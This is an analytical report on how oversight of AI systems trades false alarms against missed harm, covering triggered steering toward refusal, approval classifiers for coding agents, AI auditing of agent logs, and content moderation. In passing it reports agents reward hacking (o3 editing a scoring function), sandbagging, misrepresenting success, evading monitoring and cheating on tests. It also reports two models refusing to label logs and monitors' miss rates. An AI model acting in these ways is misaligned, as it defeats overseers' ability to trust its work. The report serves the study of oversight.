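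Supplying a replacement action is not always safe. In one of the diagnoses made afterward, Gemini 3.8 Flash changed the amount of a refund. The agent succeeded in three of five attempts when it continued from its original action, but in none of five after the change. The supervisors' false interventions may have been harmless because the supervisors were capable models that chose sensible replacements, whereas the critic was a tiny model that could only raise an alarm.

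The experiments with coding agents and robots support the idea that the form of an intervention matters, since they changed the response while keeping the alarms the same. But they compared restarts, resets and recovery movements, and did not test the critic's warnings and rollbacks against a single replacement action.

The environments also differ. The critic's agents had only 15 actions per task, while the retail agents had 80 steps, or 160 on the hardest tasks, so an unnecessary lookup used a small share of their steps. The retail simulation's final check also didn't depend on how the agent reached the correct result. Spare steps may explain little of the difference, though, because Vasudev and colleagues found that agents often failed to recover from an early interruption even with many steps left.

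Canale and Soulis also selected their runs for stability. They kept a successful run only if the agent succeeded at least 80% of the time when restarted partway through. This excluded 24 of 65 successes, the ones that a small disturbance seemed most likely to ruin. Vasudev and colleagues did not filter their tasks this way, so their critic also interrupted fragile successes.

Seventeen interventions are too few to measure a low disruption rate. Even if none of them ruined a run, a true rate of 10% would produce zero ruined runs about one time in six. A rate as high as the 56% in the critic's pilot is very unlikely.

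Neither study varied the form of intervention, the step limit or the selection of runs on its own, so the effect of each is untested. Using the critic's rollbacks and warnings in the retail simulation would isolate the effect of the form of intervention. Shortening the retail agents' step limit would test whether spare steps protected them. The effect of selecting runs may be the easiest to test, because the 24 successful runs that were excluded already exist and the same supervisors could watch them.

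## Steering a language model all the time or only on a trigger

Replacing one action changes a single step of an agent's work, while the simplest form of activation steering shifts a language model's internal numbers during every answer.

As a language model processes text, it represents each token as a list of thousands of numbers, called a hidden state, which each layer of the model revises in turn. To find the direction for a trait, such as refusing requests, engineers can record hidden states for text that shows the trait and text that does not, and subtract one average from the other. They then add the direction to the hidden state while the model is running:

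***h*′ = *h* + α*v***

Here *h* is the hidden state, *v* the direction and α the strength. If α is too small, the behavior barely changes, and if it is too large, the text stops making sense.

Steering every answer amounts to setting the overseer's threshold for intervening at zero. If 100 of 100,000 requests are harmful, constantly steering the model toward refusal produces 99,900 false interventions. How much that matters depends on how steering affects harmless answers.

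### Side effects of constant steering

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, steered three open models toward one behavior at a time, such as taking initiative, and had another model score the answers on 67 behaviors. Steering toward one behavior changed 22 to 33 others on average. The median change was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, compared with about 0.007 for steering in random directions. These figures cover the whole range of steering strengths that left the text readable, so a single moderate strength would change less.

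Many of the side effects made answers more elaborate or more terse, but others were harder to predict. In one model, steering toward thoroughness made answers disclose more uncertainty, while steering toward disclosing uncertainty made them less thorough. Ong and colleagues also found that a direction's low resemblance to the refusal direction was no evidence that it was safe, although engineers sometimes use this resemblance as a safety check.

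Steering can also damage the text. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), steered answers averaged 49 for coherence and 44 for relevance, while answers from models that were only prompted to show the same traits averaged about 88 and 80. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) recommends limiting how much ability the model may lose and checking that limit on fresh data, because a steering strength that looked safe when it was chosen can fail later.

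### Steering when the prompt meets a condition

Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, added a trigger:

1. They recorded hidden states for 4,050 harmful prompts and as many harmless ones, and extracted a "condition" direction that separates the two groups.
2. When a new prompt arrives, the software measures how closely its hidden state at one layer aligns with that direction.
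3. If the result falls on the harmful side of a threshold, the software adds the refusal direction throughout the answer. Otherwise it leaves the model alone.

The software checks only the prompt, so it cannot react to an answer that goes wrong later. Lee and colleagues tested the method on 450 harmful and 500 harmless prompts.

| | Harmful prompts refused, before and after | Harmless prompts refused, before and after |
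|---|---|---|
| **Qwen 1.5** | 45.8% → 90.7% | 0.0% → 2.2% |
| **OLMo** | 53.1% → 86.2% | 5.2% → 6.0% |
| **Hermes 2 Pro** | 19.3% → 83.3% | 1.0% → 2.4% |

Constant steering with the refusal direction instead raised refusals across all prompts, including a request to name two countries that use the euro.

Lee and colleagues chose the threshold using equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, but few real requests are harmful. If one request in a thousand were harmful, the trigger would make Hermes 2 Pro refuse 64 more harmful requests and about 1,400 more harmless ones for every 100,000 requests it received. The trigger would then be worthwhile only if answering a harmful request is at least 22 times as bad as refusing a harmless one. This ratio is rough because the measured increase in harmless refusals comes from only seven prompts.

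### Capping the hidden state

Activation capping monitors the hidden state throughout the answer. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had models play 275 roles, such as a pirate or a consultant, and compared the average hidden state across these roles with the average for the model's usual Assistant character. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, the Assistant Axis. Long conversations about emotional distress or the model's own nature pushed hidden states away from the Assistant end of the axis, and harmful answers were more common farther from that end.

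For each token, at each of several neighboring layers, capping works as follows:

1. The software measures how far the hidden state lies along the axis, written ⟨*h*, *v*⟩, where *v* has length 1.
2. If this is at or above a preset limit τ, the software changes nothing.
3. If it is below τ, the software adds just enough of *v* to bring it up to τ.

As a formula, this is

***h*′ = *h* + max(0, τ − ⟨*h*, *v*⟩) *v***

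The size of the push therefore depends on how far the model has drifted, whereas conditional steering applies its full strength or nothing.

On 1,100 prompts that used a role to elicit harmful answers, capping reduced harmful answers from Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B by nearly 60%. Such prompts had worked 65% to 89% of the time on the models in the study, so many still worked with capping. Scores for following instructions, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not fall. Lu and colleagues chose the layers and the limit by comparing results on these tests, which probably makes the method look somewhat better than it is.

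The four ability tests consist of harmless tasks, so a model that had started refusing ordinary requests would have scored lower. But the tests contain few harmless requests that look harmful, which a safety measure is most likely to block wrongly.

Capping probably also gives many ordinary answers a small push, because they fall slightly below the limit. The best limit was the 25th percentile of positions in a large sample of answers, which was close to the Assistant's own average. The limit may also be wrong for other kinds of text. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) found that limits calibrated on English do not transfer to other languages. If a language's normal state lies below the English limit, capping will keep changing answers that have not drifted.

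### What a trigger's mistakes cost

A trigger can miss harmful cases that constant steering would have corrected, and it can still fire on harmless ones. Let *t* be the share of harmful cases on which it fires and *f* the share of harmless ones. Let *r* and *d* be the recovery and disruption rates of the steering itself, with *p* again the base rate of harmful cases. If steering works equally well on the cases the trigger catches and those it misses, triggered steering beats constant steering of the same strength when

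**(1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)*dC* > *p*(1 − *t*)*rL***

The left side is the damage avoided on harmless cases and the right side is the harm that the trigger lets through.

Suppose 100 of 100,000 requests are harmful, and steering corrects 60% of harmful answers but spoils 20% of harmless ones. The trigger fires on 80% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones, and a missed error is 19 times as bad as a spoiled answer.

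| | Harmful answers corrected | Harmless answers spoiled | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No steering** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Constant steering** | 60 | 19,980 | −18,840 |
| **Triggered steering** | 48 | 999 | −87 |

The trigger removes 95% of the damage, yet leaving the model alone would still be slightly better.

A 5% false-alarm rate is a realistic target. *REACT* (2026), which steers models partway through their reasoning, accepts a trigger if it fires on at most 5% of harmless prompts and at least 60% of harmful ones. Four of its five triggers passed. However, the test used only 90 harmless prompts, so a trigger could pass with four false alarms and still have an underlying false-alarm rate of about 11%.

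False alarms are more common on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), the detector fired on 21% of such requests, and the steered model refused 94% of those. The overall refusal rate rose from 32.5% without steering to 46.3%. Sending a standard refusal whenever the detector fired gave almost the same rate, 47.5%, and blocked attacks equally well. Steering may therefore add little beyond the detector when the only aim is refusal.

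### Constant and triggered steering compared

In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) tested both constant and triggered steering on requests close to the boundary between harmful and harmless. For each of four models, they took 50 harmful prompts that the model had answered, then generated variants of each prompt. Some variants kept the harmful intent, while others were harmless but reused the wording or structure. Without steering, the models refused 18% to 40% of the harmful requests and 1% to 3% of the harmless ones.

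| | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Change in MMLU score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen 3B, constant** | 96% | 33% | −20.8 |
| **Qwen 3B, triggered** | 83% | 18% | −3.4 |
| **Mistral 7B, constant** | 90% | 37% | −21.6 |
| **Mistral 7B, triggered** | 68% | 9% | −1.2 |
| **Llama 8B, constant** | 88% | 52% | −6.2 |
| **Llama 8B, triggered** | 82% | 29% | −0.1 |
| **Gemma 4B, constant** | 87% | 72% | −17.2 |
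| **Gemma 4B, triggered** | 59% | 23% | −0.5 |

Lee and colleagues' conditional steering, the triggered method, refused fewer harmful requests than constant steering on every model but did much less damage. If a tenth of borderline requests were harmful, switching Mistral from triggered to constant steering would make it refuse about 11 more harmless requests for each additional harmful one. The switch would also lower Mistral's MMLU score by 20 points.

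With triggered steering, Llama refused ten times as many harmless requests as before, while its MMLU score barely moved. So good scores on general tests, such as those Lu and colleagues reported for capping, do not rule out needless refusals.

Adjusting the steering to each prompt sometimes worked better than a simple on-off trigger. AlphaSteer, which does this, made Qwen refuse 93% of the harmful requests and only 6% of the harmless ones, although it lowered Qwen's MMLU score slightly more than the trigger did.

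At the same strength, steering only on a trigger tends to produce fewer side effects but less of the intended effect than constant steering, simply because it steers fewer cases. In *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026), adding a trigger to an otherwise unchanged method lowered the score on the target task from 68.1 to 63.6 and raised the score on one unrelated task from 1.3 to 47.7. Few users would want the version without the trigger, but weaker constant steering might also have avoided much of the damage.

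A more informative comparison adjusts the strengths until both methods do equal damage, then compares their benefits. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, did this with factual questions, steering three models toward replying that they did not know. They measured benefit as the share of uncertain wrong answers that became "don't know", and damage as the share of correct answers that did.

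| | Constant steering | Triggered steering at equal damage |
|---|---|---|
| **Llama** | 25 points | 29 points |
| **Qwen** | 12 points | 25 points |
| **Gemma** | 15 points | 17 points |

The trigger did better each time, but for Llama and Gemma the lead was about seven questions. Sadeghi and Becker had also required the trigger to keep 80% of the benefit of constant steering at the same strength while doing at most half the damage, and only Qwen's trigger met that requirement.

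A poor trigger can do worse than a random one. *VERS* (2026) steered a model to spend less of its reasoning on doubt, and used a trigger to turn the steering off when the doubt seemed useful. Turning it off at random, equally often, gave slightly higher accuracy (87.75% against 86.75%) and cut more text (29.5% against 20.1%). The trigger preserved more useful doubt, but also a lot of redundant doubt.

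Constant steering can also outperform steering on a trigger. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent programming tasks with corrupted tests that it could pass only by cheating. Without steering, it cheated on 27% of them. Constantly adding a trained direction cut this to 0%, and the agent solved 82% of the uncorrupted tasks, up from 75%. Capping, which steers only on a trigger, cut cheating to 3% or less without a significant loss of ability. Meek and colleagues trained separate directions for the two methods, so the trigger was not the only difference. Still, the result fits the formula, since a trigger offers no advantage when constant steering does no damage.

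There is therefore strong evidence, at least for steering toward refusal, that using a trigger reduces side effects. The evidence that it achieves more than steering all the time for the same damage is weaker, and depends on having a good trigger.

### Learning when to steer from an overseer's interventions

An overseer's past interventions can supply the examples for a trigger. *Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, 2026) studied agents that had to act on one of three items, for example by sending a draft to a named person, or ask a question if the request was ambiguous. A fixed rule stood in for the human overseer and intervened when the agent asked needlessly or acted when it should have asked. An independent human reviewer almost always agreed with the rule on a sample of cases.

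The agents already asked clarifying questions too often. Four of the five models asked them on 84% to 90% of clear requests, and the fifth on 36%. In the first four, the hidden state usually indicated correctly whether a request was clear or ambiguous, even when the agent went on to ask.

Zavattari and colleagues therefore trained two detectors, one for whether the request was clear and one for whether the agent was about to ask. When both fired, the software shifted the hidden state once, just before the agent committed to asking or acting. They tested this on Qwen2.5-3B in three runs of 200 tasks, with a simulated overseer that watched only some of them.

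| Total over 600 tasks | No steering | Triggered steering |
|---|---|---|
| **Overseer interventions** | 204 | 11 |
| **Failures, including unwatched ones** | 272 | 57 |
| **Acted on an ambiguous request without asking** | 19 | 28 |

Telling the agent not to ask unnecessary questions backfired, raising interventions to 228.

The study measures the overseer's burden as the number of tasks watched plus twice the number of interventions, divided by the total number of tasks. Steering cut this burden by 73% to 91%. The figure depends heavily on which tasks the simulated overseer happens to watch, so the count of all failures is more reliable.

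Steering thus made the agent ask fewer questions, including some it needed to ask. For each additional time the agent acted without asking a necessary question, steering prevented about 25 other failures, mostly needless questions. The burden measure counts both kinds of failure equally, but sending the wrong draft could easily be more than 25 times as bad as asking a needless question. Someone able to write a request that fools the first detector could also deliberately make the agent act without asking.

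## Screening AI agents' actions and logs for misconduct

An overseer can also screen an agent's actions instead of the model's internals. Checking each action before it runs can prevent harm, but false alarms block work. Searching the logs afterward avoids these interruptions, but false alarms take up a reviewer's time, and some of the harm may already be permanent.

### Approving commands by hand

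Claude Code originally asked users to approve commands and file changes one at a time. When Anthropic introduced auto mode, it reported that users approved 93% of these requests, and by August 2026 they approved 97%. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users click without reading, though a careful user would also approve nearly all requests because most commands are harmless. Stronger evidence is that users rejected 39% of the plans the agent submitted for approval, although a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

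The 1,053 paid testers in the experiment refused 13.6% of the plainly dangerous commands, while auto mode's classifier, the model that approves or blocks actions, stopped 89% of the same commands. Only six testers refused a command that the classifier would have allowed, so adding their review to the classifier's would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. In 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode, a model grader found seriously harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested. This is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and may have used each for different work.

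### What the automatic check blocks and misses

The agent can read files and edit project files without a check by the classifier, because the user can review and reverse the edits. The classifier checks most other actions, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

The classifier's 0.4% rate of wrongful blocks is based on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents. Its 17% rate of missed overreach is based on only 52 incidents, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. Those incidents were also ones that an employee refused or someone flagged later, and the classifier may do worse on overreach that nobody noticed. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data outside the company.

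In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had authorized it. For example, a user asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history.

Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an independent test of auto mode in 128 scenarios where it was unclear what the user had permitted. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions it should have stopped, many of them file edits inside the project, which the classifier never checks. This suggests that a 17% miss rate is too optimistic when the user's instructions are vague, but 81% is not an estimate of the everyday rate, because the scenarios were hard by design.

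### A block that leaves the agent running

After a block, the agent usually looks for another way to do the task. If every block ended the session instead, even a 0.4% rate of wrongful blocks would cut many long sessions short. The table assumes that wrongful blocks occur independently.

| Harmless actions checked in a session | Chance of at least one wrongful block | Average number of retries if the agent continues |
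|---|---|---|
| **25** | 10% | 0.1 |
| **100** | 33% | 0.4 |
| **250** | 63% | 1 |
| **500** | 87% | 2 |

Over 250 checked actions, a rule that ends the session would stop most harmless sessions before they finish, while a rule that lets the agent continue adds one retry on average.

A less disruptive response justifies a lower threshold for intervening. Suppose blocking an action and forcing a retry does 1 unit of harm, ending a session does 100 units by wasting work, and a dangerous action does 1,000 units. By the basic formula, the overseer should block an action if the chance of danger is above 0.1%, but should end the session only if it is above about 9%.

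Letting the agent continue after a block is also risky, because its next attempt may be just as dangerous. If an agent proposed three equally dangerous actions in a row and the classifier independently had a 17% chance of missing each one, at least one would get through 43% of the time. Repeated blocks therefore need a limit, and auto mode calls the user after three in a row or twenty in a session.

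If wrongful blocks occurred independently, they would rarely reach either limit, since an agent would have to take about 5,000 harmless actions to accumulate twenty. But wrongful blocks can cluster, because by default the classifier treats only the code repository the agent is working in as trusted. An agent that legitimately needs a company server might be blocked at every attempt. A person can fix this by adding the server to the trusted list.

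Once auto mode reaches a limit, it goes back to asking the user for manual approval. The testers' results give little reason to rely on routine approvals, but users may pay more attention to a request that follows a series of blocked actions.

How often a classifier blocks actions does not show how useful it is. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto include a block, and calls this evidence that the classifier is useful. But at the measured rate of wrongful blocks, sessions with about 26 harmless checked actions each would produce the same 10% even if no actions were dangerous.

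### Using AI to audit logs

Log audits look for misconduct that earlier checks missed or never covered. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) tested how well five models could do this: GPT-5, GPT-5 nano, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. It also tried Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, but both refused to label the logs.

The auditors read transcripts from MALT, METR's (2025) collection of 10,919 agent runs on software and research tasks. METR is an organization that evaluates AI models. Hall and Thompson also used transcripts that showed risky behavior by agents working for real users.

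MALT includes 103 natural examples of reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing the task as intended. In one run, OpenAI's o3 had to write a program that solved programming problems, but it edited the scoring function so that every answer would pass. MALT also includes examples of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. METR produced these by instructing a model to underperform and having another model remove mentions of the instruction from the first model's reasoning. For comparison, people confirmed that 1,014 other runs were harmless.

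Hall and Thompson set the cutoff so that auditors wrongly flagged 5% of harmless runs. At that cutoff, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* gives detection rates of 98% for GPT-5 on reward hacking and 71% to 81% for sandbagging.

In METR's own tests, the best monitors caught 80% to 90% of misconduct at the same false-alarm rate. With only about 100 natural examples of reward hacking, the difference between 90% and 98% is about eight transcripts. The sandbagging results may not apply to real cases, because METR found no natural examples and warns that its prompted ones are often obvious.

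### From flags to review hours

According to OpenTools, the auditors would raise about 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 catches, so 40% of flags would be correct. A 98% catch rate and a 5% false-alarm rate produce this ratio if about 3.3% of runs contain misconduct.

MALT cannot show whether 3.3% is realistic, because METR searched for misconduct and prompted models to produce it. More than 60% of the runs that people reviewed contained some problem behavior, and METR warns against treating its frequencies as base rates. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study of 8,600 real coding sessions by the research organization Transluce, is a better guide. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of sessions and seriously evaded monitoring in about 2%. Between 2% and 4% of sessions therefore contained at least one of these behaviors, depending on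 how much they overlap.

The next table applies the same catch and false-alarm rates to 100,000 sessions. It assumes a person spends 15 minutes on each flag, which may be too little for a long transcript.

| Sessions with misconduct | Real catches | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct | Review time | Review time per catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **4%** | 3,920 | 4,800 | 45% | 2,180 hours | 33 minutes |
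| **2%** | 1,960 | 4,900 | 29% | 1,715 hours | 53 minutes |
| **0.1%** | 98 | 4,995 | 2% | 1,273 hours | 13 hours |

Spending an hour to find a serious case may be reasonable, but even in the middle row, reading every flag would take one full-time reviewer about a year. When misconduct is rarer, finding each case takes much more reviewing time.

The log auditors' 5% false alarm rate is per run, while the command classifier's 0.4% is per action, so the two can't be compared directly. In a run with 100 checked actions, the classifier has a 33% chance of raising at least one false alarm. Its false alarms can still be less of a burden in total, because each one usually makes an agent retry, while a false alarm from the log auditors takes up a person's time.

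A correct flag in the logs is also worth less than a correct block if the harm cannot be undone. After a flag, the overseer can still repair some damage and prevent repeats, so *L* in the threshold formula should include only the loss that a review can prevent. Because *L* is smaller and *C* is larger, the threshold for sending a log to a person should often be higher than the threshold for blocking a command.

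AI analysis also costs money. Hall and Thompson report that METR spent about $400,000 on AI models to help analyze evidence from the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evidence included about 1,300 transcripts, some of them millions of tokens long, and 1.2 million file fragments. The cost comes to roughly $300 per transcript, but routine screening should be far cheaper than reconstructing an incident in detail.

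Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are extremely useful for estimating how common misconduct is, but not for catching nearly every case. An estimate needs much less human review than catching nearly every case does. In the middle row of the table, a person could read a random sample of 400 of the 6,860 flags in 100 hours and estimate the base rate as 2%, give or take about 0.3 percentage points. This assumes that the 98% catch rate is right for those logs.

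Research on AI control protocols studies how to combine such checks when the agent may be untrustworthy. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) shows in an economic model that even rare random audits can deter misconduct if evidence of it survives.

### When the monitor raises no alarm

The absence of a flag is also evidence. It multiplies the odds that a case is harmful by

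(1 − sensitivity) / (1 − false-alarm rate)

If an auditor catches 98% of reward hacking and wrongly flags 5% of harmless runs, then when it doesn't flag a run, the odds of reward hacking fall to about a fiftieth of what they were (0.02/0.95). If an auditor with the same false-positive rate catches 80% of sandbagging, the odds of sandbagging in an unflagged run fall only to about a fifth. An overseer that treats both results as equally reassuring will miss too much sandbagging.

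Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, measured how an AI's reassurance affects people. Bono works at Microsoft, whose agent sorts emails that employees have reported as possible phishing (attempts to trick people into giving away passwords or opening harmful files). The trial randomly assigned 167 professional security analysts to three groups:

- The control group (52 analysts) judged emails in random order without AI.
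- The "aware" group (56) saw the agent's verdict and a short explanation, with the emails that it considered malicious first.
- The "blind" group (59) received emails in the same order as the aware group, but did not know that an AI had sorted them.

Each analyst judged 25 real emails, five of them malicious, and earned $35 to $85 for a good-faith effort, depending on speed and accuracy. The scoring gave analysts four points for each malicious email they caught and one point for each harmless email they cleared.

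The agent had made no mistakes on the original 93 emails, so Bono made some up. Each analyst received one malicious email that the agent had supposedly labeled harmless, with a plausible explanation, and one harmless email that it had supposedly labeled malicious. The aware group knew that the agent's "malicious" verdicts were right about 80% of the time and its "not malicious" verdicts about 95% of the time.

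When the agent wrongly cleared a malicious email, the aware group missed it 46% of the time, compared with 17% for the control group. That is 2.7 times as often, but each analyst saw only one such email, so the ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.4 to 5. Wrong "malicious" verdicts had no clear effect. The aware group accepted 54% of them, and the control group made the same mistake on 48% of those emails without seeing a verdict.

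The reassurance also prevented false alarms. Among harmless emails that the agent had correctly cleared, the control group called 35% malicious and the aware group 14%. The two groups were similarly good at telling malicious emails from harmless ones (*d′*, which measures this ability independently of the cutoff, was about 1.3 and 1.2). The AI's verdict mainly made analysts demand more evidence before calling an email malicious.

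Whether that was a mistake depends on how bad each kind of error is. The next table applies these rates to 1,000 emails that the AI has cleared, of which 50 are malicious, matching the 95% accuracy that analysts knew about.

| | Attacks missed | Harmless emails flagged |
|---|---|---|
| **Analysts read them and see the AI's verdict** | 23 | 133 |
| **Analysts read them without AI** | 9 | 333 |
| **Nobody reads them** | 50 | 0 |

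Seeing the verdict adds about 14 missed attacks and removes about 200 needless flags, so it is worthwhile unless a missed attack is more than about 14 times as bad as a needless flag. In the trial's scoring, a missed attack was four times as bad, so the analysts had good reason to rely on the AI. For a company, the ratio could easily be higher than 14, because one missed email can let an attacker into its network. Such a company might do better to have some analysts judge cleared emails without seeing any verdicts. Hiding only the "not malicious" verdicts would not work for long, because analysts would learn what a missing verdict meant.

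The order of the emails may explain part of the difference. In the aware group, the wrongly cleared email always came after the first five, among harmless ones, so analysts may have become less watchful regardless of the verdict. The blind group saw the same order without verdicts, so it could separate the effect of the order from that of the verdict, but Bono reports these miss rates only for the other two groups. The emails the agent actually misjudges may also be more deceptive than the ones Bono relabeled, and unaided analysts might miss more of those too.

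Microsoft's product closes the emails that the agent clears, so nobody reads them. Bono supports this, arguing that analysts mostly agree with the agent anyway. But the aware group caught 54% of the wrongly cleared attacks, or 27 of the 50 in the example. Closing the emails saves analysts from reading 1,000 of them and avoids 133 needless flags. That may be worthwhile for a busy team, but the loss of those 27 catches is not negligible.

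*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes security analysts using an AI assistant in their normal work. They reached the opposite verdict from the assistant seven times, always closing as harmless a case it had called malicious. Only one of these was a clear error by the assistant. In some, the two agreed on the facts, but the analyst considered the case harmless because the network had already blocked the traffic. The analysts never judged a case malicious after the assistant had called it harmless, either because the assistant missed no attacks or because nobody noticed the ones it missed.

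AI systems can make a similar mistake when a search of security records finds nothing. An empty result may mean no attack took place, or the query was wrong. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) tested five AI approaches to investigating security alerts and found that they often dismissed real attacks after retrieving no records. Depending on the approach, between 97 and 208 of the 225 investigations of real attacks had at least one empty result. The paper's own system, AIDA, had empty results in ten investigations and never reached a final decision without retrieving at least one record. All five approaches had missed 26 attacks, and AIDA passed 23 of these to a human analyst. AIDA differed from the other approaches in several ways, so its better searches may not account for all of the improvement.

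## Removing posts on social media platforms

Social media companies screen far more cases than any log auditor, and their false alarms remove things people wanted to say. Users of Facebook and Instagram produced hundreds of billions of posts, comments and other items in the third quarter of 2025. Meta, which owns both, removed hundreds of millions of them, less than 1% of the total.

### The path of a post

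A classifier first estimates how likely a post is to break the platform's rules. The platform then removes the post, shows it to fewer people, queues it for review or leaves it alone, depending on that estimate and how serious the suspected violation is. Users can still report a post that the classifier passes.

A removal can also count as a strike against the author. At Meta, strikes expire after a year, and an author who collects too many loses the account, according to *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) by the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions. For the worst violations, such as credible threats, one post is enough to lose the account, and Meta may also contact the police.

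People whose posts are removed can usually appeal, and the platform restores the post if it finds a mistake. But the reviewer may not be a person. By June 2026, language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of Meta's review requests, according to *Financial Times* reporting cited in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings* (Wallace, 2026).

### YouTube removes more in 2020

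When the pandemic sent YouTube's reviewers home in 2020, the company lost most of its ability to handle uncertain cases. It chose to let software remove more videos without review rather than remove only what the remaining staff had time to check. In sensitive areas it "accepted a lower level of accuracy" to catch more harmful videos, according to The Independent's *YouTube removes record number of videos as human moderators replaced by AI*.

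The removal figures below come from The Jakarta Post's *YouTube video removals soar as software enforces rules* (2020), the appeal figures from MyJoyOnline, and the reinstatement figures from TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*.

| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| **Videos removed** | About 6 million | 11.4 million |
| **Appeals** | 165,941 | 325,439 |
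| **Videos reinstated** | About 40,000 | 161,000 |
| **Reinstated, as a share of appeals** | About 24% | 49% |
| **Reinstated, as a share of removals** | About 0.7% | 1.4% |

Removals and appeals both roughly doubled, so authors appealed about the same share of removals as before, but their appeals succeeded twice as often. That is good evidence that mistaken removals became more common, unless YouTube had started to judge appeals more generously.

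Later that year YouTube brought human moderators back. Its chief product officer, Neal Mohan, said computers could not match people's understanding of cultural context, according to YouGov's *YouTube brings back human moderators*. The extra mistakes do not prove that the original choice was wrong, because the figures do not measure how many harmful videos would have stayed up under the alternative.

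### What appeals leave out

The 161,000 reinstated videos are a minimum count of YouTube's mistakes, because uploaders appealed fewer than 3% of removals. If the other removals had been wrong as often as the appealed ones, YouTube would have made about 5.6 million mistakes.

The true number was probably much lower, since people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal. Spam alone accounted for 3.2 million removals, according to Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020). But some uploaders with a good case would not have bothered to appeal either, since about two-thirds of the removed videos had ten views or fewer, and 42% had none.

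Authors also can't appeal a removal they don't know about. Meta's *Increasing Transparency through User Notifications* reports that the company's rate of notifying authors rose over one year by 9% on Facebook and 16% on Instagram, so a change in appeals may partly reflect a change in notices. If the model deciding an appeal is similar to the one that removed the post, it may repeat the mistake. Constantin (2026), in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, reports that users who lose their accounts by mistake can often appeal only to another AI system.

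Nor do appeals against removals count missed errors. A platform that removed nothing would receive no such appeals.

Two other measures avoid some of these problems. Precision is the share of removals that were correct, which a company can estimate by rechecking a random sample of removals, whether or not anyone appealed. Prevalence is the share of content views that go to violating posts. Meta estimates it by labeling samples of content, according to its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024). Both measures depend on who does the labeling.

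### Meta's change of January 2025

Meta moved in the opposite direction from YouTube, with a policy that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced in January 2025 in a video, *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes*. Meta removed millions of items a day in December 2024 and estimated that one or two in ten of those removals may have been mistakes, not counting its actions against large spam attacks.

Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) describes what the company changed:

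- It kept searching automatically for illegal content and severe violations, but for lesser ones it relied more on someone reporting the post first.
- It raised the confidence its systems needed before removing a post, and in some cases required several layers of review.
- It turned off automated systems that made too many mistakes while it worked on them.

Separate thresholds for severe and lesser violations make sense under the basic formula, because a missed threat does more harm than a missed insult. A user's report is also evidence that a post breaks the rules. But users can report a post only after seeing it, and a group whose members all approve of it may never report it. Forrester's *Meta’s Content Moderation Pivot Reflects A New Political Climate* notes that Zuckerberg accepted that Meta would catch less of the "bad stuff".

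At the same time, Meta ended its fact-checking program in the United States and loosened its rules on contentious subjects. Those decisions changed which posts count as violations. Much of the later argument confuses them with the higher thresholds, which changed how sure Meta had to be that a post broke the rules.

### Meta's figures from late 2024 to 2026

Meta's spam removals fell from 730 million pieces at the end of 2024 to 366 million at the start of 2025, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. Its removals of hateful content fell to 3.4 million, the lowest since 2018. Appeals and restored posts also fell, but fewer removals would have reduced both even if Meta had become no more accurate.

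The table follows Meta's mistakes alongside the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook, the measure that rose most clearly.

| | Enforcement mistakes | Violent and graphic content, share of views | Meta's main explanation for the change in prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Late 2024** | 10–20% of removals | 0.06–0.07% | |
| **Early 2025** | US mistakes halved | About 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and its efforts to reduce mistakes |
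| **Second quarter of 2025** | US mistakes down by more than 75% | Rose | Its efforts to reduce mistakes |
| **Third quarter of 2025** | Under 10% of removals on Facebook, under 13% on Instagram | 0.19–0.20% | New training and procedures for the people who label samples |
| **Fourth quarter of 2025** | Steady, except for a bug that briefly more than doubled wrongful removals | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automatic detection |
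| **Second quarter of 2026** | About 9% on Facebook, 8% on Instagram | 0.20–0.21% | Events in the world |

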